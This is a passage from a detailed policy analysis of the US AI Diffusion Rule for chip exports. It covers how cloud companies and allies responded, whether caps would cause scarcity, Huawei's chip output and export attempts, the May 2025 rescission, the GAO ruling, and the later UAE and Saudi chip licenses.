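Universal holders' allowances grew with their worldwide stock of chips. Glueck objected that chips running video games or business software in the United States would increase the number a company could send abroad. He compared this to letting a company export more oranges because Americans had used more apples. In his view, whether a given number of chips in a country threatens national security does not depend on how many the owner has at home.

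This criticism is largely right about the security reasoning. Seventy thousand chips in Brazil have the same computing power whether their owner has a million chips or five million. The percentages make more sense as a way of keeping most computing power in the United States and allied countries, which was another aim of the policy. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the percentages would achieve even this, because the rule restricted what American holders could add abroad but did nothing to help them build at home.

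The percentage limits gave larger companies larger allowances, but a smaller company could catch up by growing faster, because its allowance rose in proportion to its chips. CoreWeave had about 17,000 chips in 2023 and more than 250,000 at the end of 2024. If all of these had been H100s, its limit in any one middle-tier country would have risen from about 1,200 chips to 17,500. The established hyperscalers were growing far more slowly.

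The percentage limits were hardest on companies that wanted to put a large share of their chips abroad, which explains why Oracle could lose out despite being one of the largest cloud companies in the world. The limits would hardly have affected a company with a huge American business and modest foreign plans.

Glueck exaggerated the effect on foreign countries. He divided the 25 percent limit by the 7 percent limit and concluded that the 143 or so middle-tier countries had in effect shrunk to three and a half, with most of the others receiving nothing from universal holders. That follows only if a company puts the maximum in each country it enters, but it could have put 1 percent of its chips in each of 25 countries. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have built 25 clusters of 10,000 chips this way, while one with 100,000 would have had clusters of only 1,000, so spreading out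 would have been more attractive to the largest companies.

### Business lost by competitors

Cloud companies from middle-tier countries were the most likely to lose customers. Patel and colleagues noted that renting out AI chips is technically much easier than running a general-purpose cloud, which had encouraged local companies to enter the market as national champions. Many customers want only the chips and basic software, so a newcomer does not have to match the hundreds of services that Amazon sells. The best reason to think the rule would have entrenched incumbents is that it would have imposed legal barriers on these newcomers just after they had found a way to compete without building a general-purpose cloud.

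The business involved was limited, though. Patel and colleagues considered government-backed national AI projects too small to matter globally, and in their database, most existing and planned AI capacity was in the top tier, mainly in the United States. A hyperscaler could have taken over much of the Malaysian market without greatly changing its share of the world's computing power.

American neoclouds were at less of a disadvantage because they could apply for universal status themselves and could build in 18 partner countries without it. The rule set no minimum size for applicants, but the status was of little use to a small holder, whose limit in one country could be lower than the small-order limit. Small American companies were therefore at a disadvantage mainly if they wanted to build large clusters in the middle tier, and few wanted to in early 2025.

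### What the cloud companies said

Oracle, one of the large providers that the status might have favored, opposed the rule from the start. Oracle's Ken Glueck expected the company to apply for universal status, along with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but he wrote that the status "shackles" its holders to BIS permanently. He asked the new administration to withdraw the rule and propose a new one that companies could comment on. He said that American industry did not oppose stricter controls aimed at China.

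Oracle's opposition is weak evidence about the rule's effect on the other hyperscalers. If Patel and colleagues were right about Oracle's plans, it had more to lose than any of them and would have fought the rule even if it greatly helped Microsoft.

Microsoft's position is more informative because it was one of the expected winners. In January it said it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. It publicly opposed part of the rule on 27 February. GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?* contrasted this delay with Nvidia's immediate attack on the rule.

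Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* (2025) asked the government to remove the numerical caps and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. It said Microsoft's customers in those countries worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power in the future. But Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards for data centers and the strict requirements for their operators. It also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department, partly to speed up approvals. In his Senate testimony on 8 May, *Winning the AI Race*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), again asked for an end to the caps and support for the standards. He said that Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries.

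Microsoft's proposal would have suited the company better than the actual rule. It would have removed the limits Microsoft was close to reaching in Malaysia while keeping conditions it could meet more easily than most competitors. Local cloud companies would have benefited too, because the proposal would have ended the country allocations. But Microsoft praised the rule for keeping advanced chips away from operators that did not meet the standards. If the government had applied that principle strictly, even small buyers might have needed certified data centers, which the small-order exception did not require. Microsoft did not say what should happen to that exception.

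In a March response to the White House's request for ideas on AI policy, Google supported the rule's national security goals but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Fortune (2025) interpreted this as opposition to the whole rule, in contrast to Microsoft's more selective criticism. Google owned more computing power than any other company and would have had the largest allowances, so its complaint suggests it did not see the rule as a clear gain. Amazon's position is less clear.

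CoreWeave discussed export controls only in general terms, telling the Senate that badly calibrated controls could help foreign competitors and that controls should focus on real security risks. It also said regulatory uncertainty "disproportionately" affects newer companies, but it was talking about all kinds of regulation, including differences between American states. These statements are not evidence that CoreWeave considered universal status unfair.

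### The comment docket

The rule attracted 67 public comments, according to the record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). The comment period ended on 15 May 2025, which was also the compliance date. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed a month early to give the new administration time to change course. It warned of an oligopoly but did not estimate how much business smaller companies would lose. Its members sell chips, so they had a commercial interest in having many competing buyers and an even stronger one in removing the caps on sales, though this does not make the warning wrong.

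Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most detailed statement of support from a model developer. Anthropic argued that, at least in the near term, power equipment and AI chips were too scarce for companies to build everything they wanted both in the United States and abroad. Foreign governments with money and spare electricity could therefore draw projects away. The company described the limits on foreign computing power as a way to ensure that construction took place "in America and by American firms".

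Critics objected to much the same effect. Anthropic had a stake in the rule because it rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which have also invested in it. More chips in American data centers would have meant more for it to rent. Anthropic's reasoning supports the view that the rule would have favored American companies over foreign ones, but not the view that it would have favored large American companies over small ones.

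Anthropic also suggested changes that would have affected the value of universal status in opposite ways:

- Reducing the small-order limit, which it valued at about $40 million of chips per buyer, would have made the status more valuable by closing an easy alternative.
- Letting countries with good security move to a better tier would have made it less valuable, because companies there would have needed it less.
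- Requiring an agreement with the United States before high-risk countries could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies would have removed some of the freedom that universal holders had. Under the actual rule, they could apply without any such agreement.

Research organizations also filed comments, but on broader questions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* emphasized the strategic advantage of access to the most advanced models. The Cato Institute, which favors free markets, argued that American success in AI depended on spreading American models around the world.

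### Whether BIS meant to favor them

There is fairly good evidence that officials wanted to favor American cloud companies over foreign ones. The White House said it wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, and officials described American cloud providers as gatekeepers. Glueck reported that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting American hyperscalers from global competition. He replied, "we don't need a ride". Glueck opposed the rule and did not name the officials, but his account fits the rest of the evidence.

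There is much less evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to help large American companies at the expense of small ones. In the preamble, BIS gave national security and foreign policy as its reasons. It expected advanced models to bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", so it preferred operators the government had checked. Large companies were the easiest to check and the most likely to pass, so the policy could have favored them without any official intending it.

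Proving capture in the strict sense would require evidence that the hyperscalers had shaped the rule, such as records of meetings or drafts that followed their proposals. Patel and colleagues based the accusation on the rule's likely effects. Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had not consulted the industry. The association referred only to "formal" consultation, so private conversations may have taken place, but the complaints still weaken the idea that cloud companies as a group had written the rule.

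Several provisions would also be strange in a rule written to benefit American hyperscalers. Because the 50 percent limit applied only to American companies, a neocloud such as Nebius, based in Amsterdam, could have held universal status without keeping any chips in the United States. National status gave local companies a way to build their own large clusters.

Each provision's weight as evidence depends on whether it would have mattered in practice. The 50 percent limit barely restricted the largest companies in the short term. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and said that a solid majority of its computing power would stay there. Even so, a company that could choose the rule's terms would have had no reason to accept a permanent restriction on its plans. National status is weaker evidence, because BIS could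 have refused it or added conditions, and nobody knows how often it would have done so.

The hyperscalers' public opposition is good evidence against capture, but it does not show that the rule would have left competition unchanged. A company can lose revenue under a rule and still gain market share. Suppose a hyperscaler earns $100 million a year in a middle-tier country and its local competitors together earn $50 million. If the rule reduces these figures to $80 million and $10 million, the hyperscaler has good reason to oppose it because its revenue has fallen by a fifth, even though its market share has risen from 67 percent to 89 percent.

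In the middle tier, the hyperscalers would most likely have faced new costs and limits, while many local competitors would have faced tighter limits. Among American companies, the rule would probably have helped those with large domestic businesses more than those with ambitious foreign plans. Oracle was in the second group despite its size.

No one can check these expectations against market data because, as Morrison Foerster reported, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. The five American hyperscalers' estimated share of the world's AI computing power rose between early 2024 and late 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule in that period, so the increase is not evidence of what universal status would have done.

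## Objections about allies, scarcity and Chinese suppliers

Many critics of the AI Diffusion Rule worried more about how foreign governments and chip buyers would react than about which cloud companies would gain. They argued that the tiers would offend allies, that the caps would cause a shortage of computing power, and that frustrated buyers would turn to China. The last argument is the easiest to check now, because Huawei began trying to sell AI chips abroad.

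### Allies in different tiers

The rule split the European Union, placing ten of the 27 member states in the top tier, 16 in the middle and Cyprus in the bottom. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that unlimited chip sales to it were in America's interest. The two officials had already complained to the Biden administration, and they said they looked forward to talks with the next one.

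In a debate on 11 February 2025, members of the European Parliament complained that the rule challenged the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Goods normally move between member states without customs checks. But under the rule, a German company that had bought 2,000 H100s for a site in Germany would have needed a US license or universal status to move them to its own site in Poland.

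Renting chips was much easier than buying them. A Polish company could have used chips in Berlin for anything except training the most advanced closed models, so most Polish users would have suffered little practical harm. But Polish companies that wanted to own large clusters would have been worse off than German ones.

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly criticized the decision. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, complained that the rule treated NATO allies and EU members unequally.

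BIS said it chose countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion. This is a reasonable test, since a military ally can still have weak export controls. But the same EU regulation on dual-use exports applies in Poland and Germany. Member states issue their own licenses and enforce the regulation themselves, so their performance may differ. However, BIS published no comparison that would have justified treating the two countries differently.

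The uniform allocation added to the impression of arbitrariness because it came to one H100-equivalent for every 11 people in Malta, 750 in Poland and 29,000 in India.

Switzerland, which belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, was mainly concerned about large research computers. Its Alps supercomputer, which opened in 2024, has more than 10,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips. Alps would not have counted toward the Swiss allocation because its chips arrived before 2025, but a second machine of the same size would have used about a fifth of that allocation.

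India pursued the matter through its wider relationship with Washington. In February 2025, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump announced plans to draw up a joint roadmap for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India.

A letter from US senators, released by Senator Wicker's office in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, called Israel's exclusion from the top tier inexplicable. The senators did not object to the restrictions on China, but they argued that the rule put "arbitrary purchase limits" on friendly countries and that even the 18 top-tier partners would have to follow burdensome and changing regulations.

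The rule's defenders had a good reason to want controls even on friendly countries. Before the rule came out, the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Chinese companies' workarounds abroad called for a global response. If BIS had required licenses only where it had already found smuggling, intermediaries could have moved to other countries. This argument supports a license requirement for Poland, but it does not explain why Poland needed a cap when Germany did not.

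Raimondo said the policy took account of allies' desire to share in AI's benefits, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. In the middle tier, it did this mainly by doubling the allocation for governments that gave security assurances. In its April 2025 comment, Anthropic suggested going further by letting middle-tier countries earn more chips if they signed agreements with the United States on preventing smuggling. It also wanted compulsory agreements with high-risk countries that had large American data centers. These would require the countries to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling or remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

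Anthropic's proposal would have given excluded allies a way to gain better status that did not depend on BIS's initial list, which the agency had not explained. It would not have helped them quickly, though, because Anthropic also asked the government to keep the rule and its deadlines in place during any revision. The company said that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of 15 May and that a delay would give them more time.

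BIS eventually accepted the objection about allies. Kharon reported that when the agency dropped the rule, it cited the damage from "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status.

### Whether the caps would have caused a shortage

The Brookings commentary *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) gave the fullest version of the scarcity argument. It predicted that the government would create an artificial chip shortage in about 150 countries and then choose a few American companies to ration the chips. Universal holders would concentrate on about three large markets, such as India and Brazil, to use up their 7 percent limits. Even those countries would not get enough chips, and most of the others would get very little. Prices would rise, which would benefit the universal holders.

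The commentary also pointed out that advanced chips have many uses besides AI, including data analysis, graphics and optimization. A shortage could therefore hold back much of a country's economy.

This argument relied on the 25 and 7 percent limits, which applied only to companies with universal status. The commentary mentioned national status but left out the country allocations and the small-order exception, so it greatly overstated universal holders' importance as a source of chips. The percentages limited where a cloud company could put its own chips, but the commentary described them as limits on how much the company could ship to customers. Nvidia could have sold to other buyers in the same country without using any of a cloud company's 7 percent.

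The omitted provisions left a good deal of room. If there were 150 middle-tier countries, their allocations for 2025 to 2027 added up to

$$150 \times 49{,}900 \approx 7.5\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

Patel and colleagues projected 5 gigawatts of AI capacity for the middle tier in 2027. That could run about 3.6 million H100s, so the allocations were about twice the projected demand, before counting small orders or the chips of companies with special status.

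Ordinary users would have had even less reason to worry. A hospital group or a weather service could have bought up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth about $42 million, without a license. Few organizations outside the AI industry need more, so the broad economic damage that the commentary predicted was unlikely.

The total is less reassuring for countries with many large projects, because no country could use another's unused allocation. Malaysia's allocation would have filled about 4 percent of its planned capacity for advanced AI chips, and it could not have drawn on what Malta or Mongolia left unused. A company that wanted to own a large cluster in Malaysia would have faced a real shortage unless it obtained national status.

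The allocations would also have become tighter over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had bought from all makers by the end of 2025. One country's three-year allocation equals about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's 2026 shipments, and all 150 countries' allocations together equal about a third. BIS had not committed to raising the allocations. The scarcity argument was therefore weak in 2025 but would have become stronger by 2027.

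The effect on prices is harder to predict. Brookings expected the rule both to lower global demand for American chips and to raise their prices. Lower demand normally reduces prices, but the two effects could occur in different markets. In Malaysia, companies that already had chips could have charged more to rent them out. Nvidia would have had fewer customers competing for its new chips, which would have tended to lower its prices elsewhere.

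Nvidia had more demand than it could meet, so a chip it could not sell in Malaysia would probably have gone to Texas or Norway. Anthropic wrote that short supply was already limiting the computing power available to American developers and that demand for advanced chips would probably exceed supply for years. However, in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*, Forrester Research analyst Alvin Nguyen expected chip companies to lose revenue. He also expected multinational companies to need redundant systems in different regions, which would have cost them money even if total chip sales had stayed the same.

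Some supporters wanted to discourage construction abroad. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, warned in a letter to the secretaries of state and commerce that AI infrastructure could follow semiconductors, solar panels and batteries out of the country. They called export controls a key way to prevent this, but agreed with critics that the rule was overly complicated.

The small-order exception was the best answer to the scarcity argument because it protected ordinary buyers from a shortage. But Anthropic, which supported the framework, was concerned about smuggling and wanted BIS to lower the exception's limit because nobody reviewed those orders in advance. It did not propose a new figure, leaving that to the committee that reviewed validated end users. A much lower limit would have made the exception harder to abuse, but it would also have pushed more universities and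 companies into the country allocations.

### The warning about Chinese suppliers

Industry groups had warned about foreign competitors before BIS released the rule. In December 2024, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and four other groups urged the Biden administration to work with industry to avoid "inadvertently empowering adversaries". One of the four was the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

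The council made the point more directly in a letter to Raimondo in early January. Its president, Jason Oxman, wrote that the rule would "cede the global market to U.S. competitors" eager to meet the demand that American companies could not, according to Fox News. He added that the lost advantage would be difficult or impossible to regain. Freifeld also reported on the letter for Reuters.

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release. In the company's statement, Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, though he did not name any Chinese rival. He also wrote that the rule would control technology found in gaming computers, which was misleading because the rule had an exception for graphics cards.

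The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told TechTarget that making countries choose between the United States and China could alienate partners and strengthen China's position. Brookings expected Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains outside US jurisdiction and form closer technology ties with China.

Building such a supply chain would have been very difficult, because a country would have needed new manufacturing equipment as well as a new chip design to escape the foreign direct product rules. From 2025 to 2027, Huawei was the only realistic alternative supplier of any size.

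Anthropic argued in April 2025 that Huawei's chips were not good enough or plentiful enough to replace American ones. It cited data showing that the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's newest AI chip, performed about half as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. It also reported that only about 20 percent of the earlier Ascend 910B chips came out of the factory without defects, and that Huawei's software lagged far behind Nvidia's.

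Poor energy efficiency would not have put off many buyers. By Anthropic's figures, a cluster of 910Cs with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 9.5 megawatts for the chips alone, compared with 4.7 megawatts for GB200s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $3.3 million a year, which is small next to the price of the chips. Whether Huawei could make enough 910Cs mattered more.

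### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Huawei therefore makes different models depending on which memory it can get:

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
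|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese or smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 0.79 | 339,000 |

The last two columns are calculated from the chips' published speeds, and the total agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents. The newer 950 has a lower rating than the 910C because Huawei reduced the area of its processors, probably to get more working chips from a Chinese factory.

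Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, and at most 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated about 4 percent for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

Huawei's whole output for 2026 would fill about 18 country allocations, but that would leave no chips for China. If Huawei exported a tenth of its output, it would supply 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than two countries' allocations.

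Huawei has little reason to export even that many while Chinese customers are short of chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company could not meet demand and had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia's chips for training and used Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

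The H100 comparison somewhat understates Huawei's appeal for running existing models. Running a large model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, though Nvidia's better software would still give it an advantage. A foreign government that wanted to run existing models rather than train new ones could reasonably consider Huawei if it could get the chips.

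The shortage should outlast the period the caps covered. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China produces for it that year, the figure would rise to only about 11 percent. These forecasts depend on how quickly Chinese factories improve, but they would have to be far too low for Huawei to have replaced American suppliers by the end of 2027.

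### Huawei's attempts to sell abroad

Huawei's export record fits these estimates. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 but completed no sales. It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs. In June 2026, the head of its Latin American cloud business said Huawei was considering sending Ascend chips to the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

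In August Huawei bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, 1,408 for training models and 600 for running them. Stan said the deal could be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. The US State Department responded by trying to put together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

The order was tiny by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. Even if all 2,008 chips were 950s, they would have a combined rating of

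$$2{,}008 \times 8{,}000 \approx 16.1\ \text{million TPP}$$

or about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Egypt could have bought the same computing power from Nvidia under the small-order exception, without a license and without using its allocation. The caps would not have given it a reason to choose Huawei.

Malaysia was considering a larger purchase. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported in September that the country was leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million project to gain more control over national data, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* named state-linked Telekom Malaysia as the project's manager and called the plan the first known case of a foreign government preferring Chinese AI chips to American ones. But the government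 had not announced a supplier, and Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) said the number of chips was unclear.

If Malaysia spent the entire budget on 910Cs at an assumed $20,000 each, it would get about 24,700 chips, or 19,500 H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit at that price, since the project also needs buildings and other equipment. Even so, it is 39 percent of the allocation Malaysia would have had, so the computing power would have fitted within the rule, as in Egypt.

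Both governments considered Huawei more than a year after BIS had abandoned the caps, so the caps were not necessary to make Chinese chips attractive. Malaysia said it wanted control over its data. The rule made renting from American cloud companies easier than owning a large cluster, and a government that wants to control its own data may dislike renting even if it provides enough computing power. The comparison of chip numbers does not capture this weakness in the rule. The rule could have increased such governments' interest in Huawei even if Huawei could not have supplied many of them.

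The rule also denied universal or national status to any company that relied on advanced chips from China, so a company that made a large purchase from Huawei could have lost access to far more American chips. Harithas saw a limit to this deterrent, because middle-tier companies that cut their ties to China would still have been at least a generation behind the frontier.

On 30 November 2026 Huawei began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that the service had opened to Chinese customers two months earlier and that Huawei had designed it to sustain training for 40 days. Renting lets Huawei reach foreign customers without selling them chips. But the computing power comes from the same limited chip production, so whatever foreign customers rent is unavailable to Chinese ones.

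## The May 2025 rescission and the case-by-case deals that followed

BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by press release, two days before exporters had to start complying. The Commerce Department issued two versions of the release. In a document dated 12 May 2025, it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated 13 May, that it had "announced" one. The difference came up in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commerce told the GAO that it had only begun the repeal and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was finished.

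The immediate change was an instruction from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), telling enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also promised a regulation to formalize the repeal and, later, a replacement. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries in the lower tiers. Cooper (2025), in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, quoted an official complaint that it was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS did not mention universal status or any advantage for large cloud companies.

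### Guidance on Chinese chips, training and smuggling

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. In each, it told companies how it would interpret the existing rules, though none of the documents was a regulation.

The guidance on Chinese chips relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation of the export rules has occurred or is about to occur. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS presumed that Chinese companies had probably designed or made their advanced chips with American software or equipment they lacked permission to use. BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company anywhere in the world that used such a chip could therefore face US penalties, unless BIS had authorized the chip's production and sale. BIS made an exception for buyers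 who only wanted to take a chip apart and study it.

The guidance let Washington threaten Huawei's foreign customers without relying on the AI Diffusion Rule. A company that relied on Chinese chips would have been ineligible for universal or national status under the rule. Telekom Malaysia could face a penalty under the guidance just for running the Huawei 910Cs that Malaysia was considering in September 2026, though BIS might hesitate to punish a friendly government's company.

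In its policy statement on AI training, BIS did not withdraw its view that renting out computing power is not an export, but it warned that American companies might need a license to support certain customers, and that suppliers might need one to send them chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes a two-step test. A company first had to ask whether it was helping to train an AI model for a customer headquartered in China or another embargoed country. If it was, it had to investigate whether the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that found no such purpose could apparently still rent chips to a Chinese company to train a commercial language model.

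In the third document, BIS listed warning signs of smuggling, such as a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022 or one that shared an address with a company on a restricted-party list. It advised sellers to trace a customer's ownership, visit its data center and obtain signed statements about how the customer would use the chips. These checks were voluntary, but BIS said it could treat a failure to make them as an aggravating factor if a violation came to light.

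### What exporters had to do

After May 2025, the 2023 controls again determined in practice whether a seller needed a license. A seller could ship any number of chips to an Indian company in India or a Malaysian company in Malaysia without one, but still had to screen the buyer and look for warning signs. The country allocations and universal and national status no longer mattered.

Exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed US approval because the 2023 controls covered them, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The government had therefore given up control over the number of chips that went to India or Malaysia but kept it for two of the richest prospective buyers. Its negotiations over the next year concentrated on those two.

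The rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were less clear because of a drafting change. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to send the most powerful chips to companies headquartered in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, making it part of the worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the older one.

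BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, that the older requirement still applied, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The non-enforcement policy had never covered chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another embargoed country or Macau. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had, but did not define the term.

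BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule in place without enforcing it, which may have made chip purchases through foreign subsidiaries easier for a year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributed this opening to the Commerce Department's announcement and said it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime.

### Eighteen months on the books

The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS repealed most of it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO whether the press release fell under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule by a special procedure.

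The GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the planned repeal was not yet a rule, because Commerce had not taken the necessary steps. But it found that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the framework was a rule, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. Commerce had argued that the announcement only told the public how it would use its discretion.

The GAO rejected this argument because it distinguished between delaying enforcement of a duty and removing the duty. In 2024 it had accepted a 12-month break from penalties for student borrowers who missed payments, because the payments remained due and interest kept accruing. BIS, by contrast, had lifted the AI Diffusion Rule's obligations for everyone and set no end date. Commerce had also told the GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to present the policy as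 an internal staffing matter.

The decision changed little in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. Congress could have rejected the non-enforcement policy, but only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The law firm Pillsbury saw a longer-lasting risk for exporters. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a shipment to India in June 2025 could in theory lead to a penalty as late as June 2030, under another administration. The exporter would have a good defense because it had relied on a public statement by the agency in charge, but Pillsbury still advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule.

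### Agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

President Trump was touring the Gulf when BIS dropped the rule. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report, based on two people familiar with the talks, about a draft agreement with the Emirates. Under the draft, the country would import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. The Emirati company G42 would receive 100,000 of them each year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. For every data center G42 built in the Emirates, it would have to build a similar one in the United States.

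The number of chips understates the size of the deal because newer chips are so much faster. By the figures Harithas used, an Nvidia GB300 has a rating of about 59,900 TPP, or 3.8 H100s. (It does especially well on this measure because of its speed with 4-bit numbers. By 8-bit speed it equals about 2.5 H100s.) If G42 had received only GB300s for three years, its share would have come to

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 59{,}900}{15{,}830} \approx 1.14\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

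This agrees with the range of 1 million to 1.5 million in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). It is about 23 times the country allocation that the Emirates would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule. But G42's share was only three and a half times the 320,000 H100-equivalents that a company with national status could have had there in 2027. Reuters reported that G42 would get three or four times what the old rule had offered the country, so its sources were probably comparing the deal with national status.

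That same week, the US and UAE presidents unveiled the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In the official announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. G42 would build the campus, and according to TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up*, only American technology companies and approved cloud providers would have access to its computing power.

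The licenses took longer, and American operators got theirs first:

| Date | Recipient | What the US government allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | American companies with data centers in the Emirates | Nvidia chips worth tens of billions of dollars |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
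| 10 July 2026 | The Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies in the Emirates | AI chips without a license |

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the October licenses included nothing for G42. The Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* linked the approval to concrete Emirati plans for matching investment.

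In November, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the licenses for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still discussing the requirements with both companies.

Each license covered about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the old country allocation. That was a third more than one company could have had under national status in late 2025, although that ceiling was due to rise to 2.69 billion by the second quarter of 2026. The first approvals therefore gave these two companies about as much as the Biden administration's rule might have if they had qualified. The draft agreement of May 2025 would have allowed far more, since 35,000 chips was about a third of the annual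 number it had set for G42.

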